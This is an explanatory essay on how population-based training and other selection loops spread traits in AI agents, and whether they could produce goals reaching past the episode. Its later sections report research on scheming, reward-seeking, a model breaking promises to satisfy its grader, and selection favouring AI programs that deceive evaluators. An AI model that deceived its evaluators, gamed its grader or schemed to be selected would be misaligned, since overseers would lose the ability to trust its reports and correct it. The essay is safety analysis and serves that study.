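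In a population of 40 where the bottom fifth copies the top fifth, eight agents copy eight others. If the top eight are the only agents that carry a habit, each carrier leaves two agents on average, so the average of w × z is 8 × 2 / 40, or 0.4. Subtracting the average of w (1) times the average of z (0.2) gives a covariance of +0.2, and the share of carriers rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If training then removes the habit from half of the 16 carriers, the second term is −0.2 and the share returns to 0.2.

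The equation holds for any trait in any population, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. It can't predict how many copies carriers will leave or how much of the trait training will remove. It also describes one round at a time, whereas a lineage's long-run growth (its lineage exponent) depends on the product of its growth factors over many rounds.

### How fast a habit can take over

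Suppose one of the 40 agents acquires a habit that always puts its carriers at the top, and training leaves the habit alone. On the average path, it spreads like this:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |

As in the earlier example with 80 agents, the number of carriers doubles each round until they fill the top places, then grows by a fixed amount, here eight a round. Actual runs vary because each agent in the bottom fifth picks its parent at random. The first carrier has about a one in three chance of leaving no extra copy in the first round. Allowing for this randomness, takeover takes 7.7 rounds on average.

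No rare trait can beat doubling under this rule. If training leaves the habit in a fraction s of its carriers each interval, their number changes by a factor of at most 2s per round. The habit can spread only if s is more than one half:

| Carriers that keep the habit through training | Growth per round while rare | Where the number settles, just before copying |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | × 0.8 | 0 of 40 |
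| 50% | × 1.0 | No steady growth |
| 60% | × 1.2 | 12 of 40 |
| 75% | × 1.5 | 24 of 40 |
| 90% | × 1.8 | 36 of 40 |

A habit can pass this test and still never spread to the whole population. At 75 per cent, copying raises the number of carriers from 24 to 32, and training then reduces it to 24 again.

These figures are the best case because they assume that carriers always rank at the top. If carriers reach the top fifth only half the time and otherwise rank in the middle, they leave 1.5 copies on average, and more than two-thirds of those copies must keep the trait through training for it to spread.

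The condition would not apply if copies inherited only their parents' starting weights. Frank describes an experiment in which each network learned for a while and then passed on its starting weights instead of its trained ones. Learning affected which networks succeeded, but it could not gradually remove an inherited trait over generations.

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* analyses the opposite extreme, a limiting case in which the weights settle between rounds into a pattern that depends only on the hyperparameters, wherever the weights started. Selection then can't act on behaviour inherited through the weights, only on the hyperparameters. The paper proves that, if one setting is fittest and selection is strong enough, the population's average hyperparameters move towards it.

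### Interval, population size and noise

Most PBT runs fall between these extremes, and the selection interval largely determines where. Suppose training removes a habit at a steady rate, so that half of its carriers lose it every 4 million steps. The intervals in the 2017 reinforcement-learning experiments ranged from 1 million to 10 million steps. At the shortest interval, 84 per cent of carriers would keep the habit until the next round and it could spread, but at the longest only 18 per cent would keep it and it could not. When training erodes a trait steadily, the interval must be shorter than the trait's half-life to meet the more-than-half condition.

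In the cooperation experiment, the published rules are simple enough to estimate how quickly training removes the habit. If p is a learner's probability of defecting and α its learning rate, the average update moves the number behind its policy towards defection by

α × p(1 − p) / 2

per step. Learning rates started anywhere between 0.01 and 1. Following the average update, a learner that cooperates 90 per cent of the time would fall to 50 per cent in about 27 steps at the highest rate and about 2,700 at the lowest. An interval of 100 steps would therefore erase cooperation in the fastest learners and leave it almost untouched in the slowest.

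Large populations are more likely to contain an exceptionally cooperative learner, and they may also have helped because they are more likely to contain a cooperative learner that learns slowly. The cooperative habit lasts longest in such a learner, and copying passes on both the policy and the learning rate. About one learner in 100 starts in both the most cooperative tenth and the slowest tenth. A population of ten has roughly a one in ten chance of containing one of these learners, while a population of 1,000 contains about ten. Krueger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

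Large populations also reduce the role of luck in selection, which mattered here because the score was only the reward at the last step of each interval. A learner that cooperates 90 per cent of the time and one that defects 90 per cent of the time each have a 9 per cent chance of the best reward, +1/2, and a 9 per cent chance of the worst, −1. They differ only in how often they earn the two rewards in between. The choice of which learners to copy depends on two such scores in a population of ten but on 200 in a population of 1,000, where lucky and unlucky scores are more likely to cancel out.

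Noise weakens the selection term even in a large population, because carriers miss the top fifth more often. Suppose a rare habit adds 10 points to an agent's score and everyone's scores follow a bell curve. The wider the scatter, the more of the habit training has to leave in place:

| Standard deviation of scores | Carrier's chance of reaching the top fifth | Average copies per carrier | Carriers that must keep the habit |
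|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 95% | 1.95 | More than 51% |
| 10 points | 56% | 1.53 | More than 65% |
| 20 points | 37% | 1.28 | More than 78% |
| 40 points | 28% | 1.14 | More than 88% |

Averaging scores over 40 episodes, instead of the ten used in the 2017 reinforcement-learning experiments, would halve the scatter caused by luck in individual episodes. This would strengthen selection for whatever raises the score, including habits the designers don't want.

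### Takeover by chance

A trait can also take over without affecting the score. Its covariance with copying is then zero on average, but in any single round its carriers may happen to do better or worse than others. *Structural Drift* (2010) defines the biological version, genetic drift, as the change in genotype frequencies caused by random sampling. Noisy scores make such effects larger in small populations, as *The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem* found for an algorithm that evolves solutions by selection.

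If rank were pure luck, each of 40 founders would have a one in 40 chance of its line eventually taking over. Any particular trait would therefore be unlikely to spread this way, but some founder's line always takes over in the end. A founder's network has many harmless peculiarities, and those that survive training spread with its line.

How quickly one lineage takes over a population gives some indication of whether chance is responsible. If 40 agents were ranked at random every round, one lineage would take roughly 130 rounds on average to fill the population, while a trait that always wins would take fewer than eight. Chance is harder to rule out in longer runs, such as the 2017 reinforcement-learning experiments, which allowed up to 250 rounds.

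Researchers who study search algorithms measure drift with a neutral bit, a part of the solution that has no effect on its score. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) estimates how long a neutral bit's probability takes to move away from the middle in methods that keep a separate probability for each bit. A PBT designer could add a similar check by giving every agent a dummy hyperparameter that the system copies and mutates but never uses. If the discount factor moved no more consistently across runs than the dummy, a rise in the discount factor in any one run would be weak evidence that selection favoured it.

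### Hitchhiking on a winner

A trait's rapid spread does not rule out hitchhiking, in which a useless trait spreads because its carrier won for another reason. The term comes from genetics. *An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking* (2007) describes a neutral gene variant that becomes common because it is on the same chromosome as a beneficial mutation. Recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes in their offspring, can separate the two, and it does this more often when they are further apart.

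In ordinary PBT, an agent copies another's entire network, so weights are not recombined. If an agent wins through better scouting and also has a pointless habit of building one extra depot, its copies inherit both. The habit then spreads as fast as the scouting does, until training removes it. Even a harmful habit can spread this way if the scouting helps more than the habit hurts.

*On the Workings of Genetic Algorithms* (2009) argues that hitchhiking is most extreme when recombination is absent. In its simulations without recombination, parts of the solution that were not under selection quickly became nearly identical across the population, whereas they changed much more slowly with recombination. The simulations without recombination still found better solutions, so selection can improve solutions even when hitchhiking is heavy.

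Selection makes the results harder to interpret. *Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions* (2024) presents a method that searches populations of solutions for the features that make them good. The method worked best on populations that had not yet evolved. The paper suggests this may be because evolution had mixed poor traits in with good ones in the evolved populations.

The Price equation has the same limitation. Its covariance term is positive whether a trait causes success or merely accompanies it, so neither a positive covariance nor a high final share proves that selection favoured the trait itself.

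A family tree can help show whether a trait helped a lineage succeed or only spread alongside a change that did. When an important change spreads through a population, every earlier change in the same line spreads with it. *Credit Assignment in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) therefore gives an earlier change no credit if it is linked to the current population through only one later change. Suppose an agent acquires a habit and leaves a single successful copy, which then discovers a strategy that spreads through the whole population. Every agent may end up with the habit, but the tree shows only one success after the habit appeared, and the strategy explains it. The evidence that the habit helped would be stronger if several branches with it had each outgrown their rivals for different reasons.

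Hitchhiking can happen in the inner loop too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation to a single language model, treating its possible answers as the population. Training makes some answers more likely and others less, which changes how common their traits are. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on an answer's quality, but a trait that happened to accompany quality became more common.

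They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions were right, five of the nine training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests, but none did when a quarter or fewer were right. This is a less clear case of hitchhiking than the simulation, because following suggestions that are usually right also earns reward. But it still shows that gradient learning can also spread habits nobody chose to reward, so a surprising trait in a PBT population may not have come from the outer loop.

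### Selection in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) measured how far lines of descent grow and die out with and without selection. Each population had 20 language model agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each question.

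Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token condition, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace each one, the system picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had the model write a variation of that agent's prompt. The agents never learned the payment rules and had no memory of earlier rounds.

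In a third, neutral condition, nobody paid or earned anything. The system removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. Averages over ten runs of each condition were:

| | Token condition | Accuracy condition | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder lines left, out of 20 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Largest line's share of the final population | 93% | 47% | 32% |
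| Agents replaced per round | 1.99 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 10% | 37% to 94% | 38% to 67% |

The neutral condition shows how much lines of descent change through random replacement alone. Two-thirds of the founder lines disappeared without any selection, and the largest survivor grew from one agent in 20 to almost a third of the population. The token condition replaced agents at nearly the same rate, so its 93 per cent is good evidence of selection. The comparison understates selection in the accuracy condition, because that condition lost more lines than the neutral one with little more than a third as many replacements.

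The neutral condition also controls for bias in the rewriting. If the model tends to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them, accuracy could rise even without the market. That tendency belongs to the second term of the Price equation. Accuracy did rise in the neutral condition, but not by enough to rule out chance with only ten runs. The accuracy market ended 27 percentage points above the neutral condition's final 67 per cent, and the token market ended 57 points below it. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the accuracy market look like the stronger influence.

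The token market didn't reward wrong answers. Agents that wrote less paid less, but they also did less reasoning and made more mistakes. Across all the agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. This link comes from how the model solves problems, so it appears in run after run, unlike a trait that hitchhikes on a lucky founder. Repeating an experiment can show that a trait spread by chance, but it won't separate two traits that are linked by how the model works.

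The market had no gradient learning, and an agent's prompt did not change while the agent survived. Selection therefore had to overcome only the changes introduced when prompts were rewritten. In a PBT population, by contrast, if gradient learning works against a trait, the population can lose it during every interval between selection steps.

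## Would agents selected this way have goals that reach past the episode?

An outer loop copies agents based on what they do, regardless of why they do it. A population could therefore fill up with agents whose play helps in later episodes even though none of them has a goal about later episodes. An agent has a goal if it represents some outcome and picks actions because it predicts they will bring that outcome about. The agents in this population could instead have habits, which are tendencies to act in a certain way in certain situations regardless of the consequences.

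The case that population-based training (PBT) could produce goals about later episodes rests on five premises:

1. The outer loop copies weights.
2. Some differences in weights change what happens in later episodes.
3. Copies inherit those differences and keep them through further training.
4. The score used for selection registers the later effects.
5. What spreads is a goal about later episodes, not just a habit that happens to help there.

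### From copied weights to lasting traits

Copying an agent's weights can spread a goal as easily as a skill. This argument applies to population-based training (PBT) and, more loosely, to developers who train several versions of a model and build the next one on the best. It doesn't apply to the many systems that never copy a successful learner's weights over another's, including the AlphaStar league published in October 2019.

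When every match starts afresh, differences between agents may have no effect on later matches. In StarCraft, agents can still affect later matches through routes such as matchmaking, but these respond only to lasting habits and only slightly. Resetting is a design choice, though, and some newer agents work without it. *No Reset* (2026) studies agents that work through sequences of tasks and carry their history from one task to the next. One version of the training gave agents credit for later tasks as well as the current one, while an otherwise identical version rewarded only the current task. Agents that got credit for later tasks kept improving, and the others levelled off sooner, even though the comparison counted only the reward for the current task. This suggests that agents can make their own later tasks easier. The designers deliberately put that credit into the inner loop, but an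 outer loop that scored agents over whole sequences could also supply it.

A trait must also survive the gradient training between rounds of selection, which over time removes habits that reduce reward within the episode. A goal that reaches past the episode may last longer. Suppose an agent aims to be copied, and wins its matches because winning leads to more copies. It makes the same moves as an agent that aims only to win, so it earns the same reward and training has no behaviour to correct.

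Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to doubt that such a goal would persist. An agent that wins only as a means to something else needs extra machinery to check whether winning still serves its purpose. If winning always does so during training, nothing maintains that machinery, and it may degrade until the agent simply aims to win. This is a conjecture, and nobody knows how quickly it would happen.

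The later effects also have to change the agent's score. Scores are noisy, and an effect too small to change an agent's rank gives it no extra copies. But even a small average advantage can add up over many rounds. If carriers of a rare trait in a large population leave 5 per cent more copies than average, their number grows about 130-fold in 100 rounds, provided that training doesn't alter the trait. If training removes the trait from one carrier in 20 each round, their number slowly shrinks instead. Weak selection can therefore spread only traits that gradient learning hardly changes. The best candidate would be a goal that only breaks ties, so that an agent with two equally good ways to win picks the one that helps it in later matches.

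### A cooperator that represents nothing

Even if all of this holds, selection may spread only a habit. In the cooperation experiment by Krueger and colleagues, PBT often produced learners that behaved as if they cared about the next step. But each learner's whole policy was a single number, so it could not represent a next step. Selection copied the learners' weights, preserved their behaviour and rewarded the later effects of that behaviour without giving them a goal.

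So selected behaviour alone doesn't show that an agent has a goal. But the experiment can't show that selection favours habits over goals, because these learners were too simple to have goals. A larger agent could develop the same behaviour through either a habit or a goal.

AlphaStar is much larger, but its inputs cover only the current match. They don't describe the league, its win-rate estimates or its rules for freezing and resetting agents. Such an agent might acquire a tendency that helps in later matches, but it has very little information from which to model them.

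A language model, by contrast, could work out that a high score will lead to more copies of itself, because its training text can include descriptions of reinforcement learning, PBT and the company training it. It could then look for ways to influence later episodes that none of its ancestors had tried.

### Telling a habit from a goal

Habits and goals predict different behaviour when the link between an action and its consequences changes. Suppose an agent that can read the rules has learned to cooperate in the game against its past self. Before any further training, researchers describe a changed version of the game and watch what the agent does:

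| Version of the game | Habit of cooperating | Goal of reward now | Goal of reward over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| The game picks the "previous action" at random | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| A new action has the costs and later benefits that cooperating used to have; cooperating now only costs | Cooperates | Defects | Takes the new action |

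In the unchanged game, an agent with the habit and an agent with the long-term goal behave the same way. Cutting the link to the next step shows which agent has the habit, and adding the new action shows whether an agent will seek later reward by unfamiliar means. The one-parameter learner could only continue as before, because it cannot take a description as input.

Testing the agent in a single changed game would not be enough, since it might have a broader habit, such as choosing whatever the instructions present as an investment. Brown and Young (2026) used a more suitable scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, where they studied over 100 training sequences and observed the resulting agents in more than 250 environments outside their training.

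*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The objection has some force, because any behaviour can also be described by a long enough list of habits. But a developer only needs to know which description predicts what the agent will do next, and can leave open whether the agent truly has a goal. A short description that keeps working in new games is more useful than a list that needs another entry for each game.

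Researchers who look inside the network face a different problem, because a pattern of internal activity that represents a goal in one agent may represent something else in its descendants after more training. Soubki and colleagues avoided this in their experiment on internal traits by training only the layers above the one they measured. PBT usually trains whole networks, so researchers would need to find the pattern again in each descendant.

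### The episode that training incentivises

Whether a goal reaches past the episode depends on where the episode ends. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, which is whatever unit seems natural to the designers, from the incentivised episode, which is the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. If training runs from January through June, no update can depend on anything that happens in July, so the incentivised episode lasts six months at most. It can be far shorter than the training run, as it was for an AlphaStar main agent, which trained for 44 days but whose incentivised episode was a single match.

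An outer loop can lengthen the incentivised episode. In Capture the Flag, an agent went at least 1,000 matches between mutations, and what it learned early in that period could affect whether a rival copied it at the end. The incentivised episode can also extend past the selection interval, because a lineage that survives several rounds can benefit from something an ancestor did. In the experiment by Krueger and colleagues, PBT favoured cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. To find the incentivised episode, a designer has to trace every way an action can affect the survival of the weights that produced it.

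Carlsmith is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model scores well during training as a way to gain power later, for the sake of a goal that extends beyond the incentivised episode. If PBT selected agents for doing well over 1,000 matches, the incentivised episode would span all 1,000. An agent that came to aim for doing well over those matches would have a goal that reached past the single match but stayed within the incentivised episode. It would not be scheming, because training had pushed it towards that goal, although the goal's horizon would be longer than the designers had in mind.

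The incentivised episode limits only the direct pressure from training. An agent that learns to value winning might value it with no time limit, because goals don't automatically come with one. As long as caring about distant wins never makes the agent lose a match, training won't push it to stop caring about them.

### Which motivations training selects

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motivations lead an AI to act in ways that strengthen those same motivations. In their basic model, reinforcement learning is the only form of selection, and an AI goes on to influence events in deployment, when people put it to use. Several very different motivations can then produce the highest-scoring behaviour:

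| Motivation | What the AI aims for | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | High reward in training | Usually the current episode |
| Influence-seeker | Keeping its influence on behaviour through deployment | At least until deployment |
| Schemer | Something it can achieve only if selected, such as long-term power | Beyond deployment |
| Kludge | A mixture of narrower motivations, which may include plain habits | Any, or none |

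High scores alone therefore can't reveal an agent's horizon. Mallen and Shlegeris use other considerations to judge which motivation is most likely. Many different long-term goals would make an AI a schemer, which favours scheming if training is about equally likely to produce any of them. But an AI that simply wants reward can skip the reasoning about why reward serves a distant goal, and acting from habit is faster still. History also matters, since an early penalty may stop an AI from ever trying a strategy again. Similarly, *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* notes that reward can act only on the motivations that exploration reaches. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by the model's originator, acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI might revise its motives by reflecting on them.

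Situation-specific habits work well when training covers only a few kinds of situation. In unfamiliar situations, an AI without a suitable habit does better if it can work out what will earn reward, so varied training should favour more general motivations. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be before such reasoning takes over. The boundary is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each time the reasoning becomes ten times rarer, the variety needed grows by a roughly constant factor. This doesn't imply longer horizons, because an agent can seek reward in every environment and still care only about the current episode. It also gives little reason to expect general motivations in a StarCraft league, where the opponents vary but the game is always the same.

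*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) gives a more general account of why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures on a trait, and was checked on several training set-ups. The framework covers model traits in general, so it doesn't by itself give a reason to expect long horizons over short ones.

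In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on beliefs about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences are swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise.

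A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, but only 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A fixed habit can't easily explain why the rate changes with what the model has learned about the grader. But the test doesn't separate a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some later end, so it reveals little about whether the model's goals reach past the episode.

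The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. OpenAI has published more direct evidence about horizon, a reasoning trace in which a model trying to pass a test wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". That horizon is explicitly short, but we can't tell from one trace how common it is.

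Researchers could also test whether a language model has goals that reach past the episode by changing its beliefs. They could teach one copy that giving up reward now leads to easier tasks later, teach another copy that it does not, and compare how often each gives up reward. The first copy should do so more often if selection produced a goal about later tasks, whereas the two should behave alike if it produced only a habit of giving up reward.

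### When deceiving the evaluators pays

Selection can also favour deception, which would make any such test less reliable. Harris showed this in the model of self-designing AI programs by assuming that a program's fitness is the sum of a part that reflects real capability and a part that comes from deceiving its evaluators. Under the conditions that make fitness climb to its highest reachable level (an upper limit and locked copies), selection favours both, because each adds to the total.

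Suppose capability adds up to 10 units of fitness and deception adds up to 3. A fully capable, honest program then has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable, fully deceptive one has 13. If both lines start at the same size and copy themselves unchanged, the deceptive line is about 14 times as large after ten generations.

Deception can spread without any program aiming at later generations, because it raises a program's fitness in the same generation in which it fools the evaluators. Harris does not attribute intentions to the programs and treats the successors they design as the mechanical output of their code. The result concerns traits that raise fitness, whether or not a goal lies behind them. Harris suggests rewarding programs for results on well-defined computational tasks instead of relying on human judgement, which would make deception less likely to raise fitness.

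### Developers as an outer loop

Developers test a trained model, decide whether to release it, and change the training if they dislike what they find. Mallen and Shlegeris treat this as selection on top of reinforcement learning. For example, developers can offer a model a high reward for harmful behaviour and make clear that the offer is real. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An influence-seeker declines, because it could lose its place in deployment by accepting. Such tests ideally select for the motivations that developers want, but if they can't identify influence-seekers and schemers, they also select for those, and both have goals that reach past the episode.

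Some of this selection acts on training recipes instead of weights. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models training recipes as a population in which the fitter ones leave more successors. A model trained from scratch inherits only the recipe, so a goal could spread this way only if the recipe tends to produce it in each new model.

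One reason to think gradient learning dominates is that it adjusts a model's weights repeatedly throughout training, while developers may choose among only a handful of finished models. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a certain goal, and having it guarantees the best test results. Choosing the best of eight independently trained candidates then raises the chance of getting a model with that goal from 0.1 per cent to only 0.8 per cent. PBT selects far more often, but agents in a StarCraft population see only the current match and have little chance of forming a goal about later ones. Gradient learning probably shapes those agents' goals more than selection does.

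The same arithmetic supports scrutinising any outer loop when gradient learning often produces the goal. If one candidate in five has it, choosing the best of eight raises the chance that the chosen agent has it from 20 to 83 per cent. The goal could be common if it does not lower reward during training, as the basic model of Mallen and Shlegeris allows for both influence-seekers and schemers. Even a single choice by the developers would then matter a great deal.

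Giving the inner loop a shorter horizon might not help. Mallen and Shlegeris consider methods that reward a model's process instead of its outcomes, much like the one Farquhar and colleagues tested. They argue that these methods leave schemers exactly as fit as before. A schemer wants to be selected because of what it can do afterwards, so it will follow an approved process as readily as it would pursue a good outcome.
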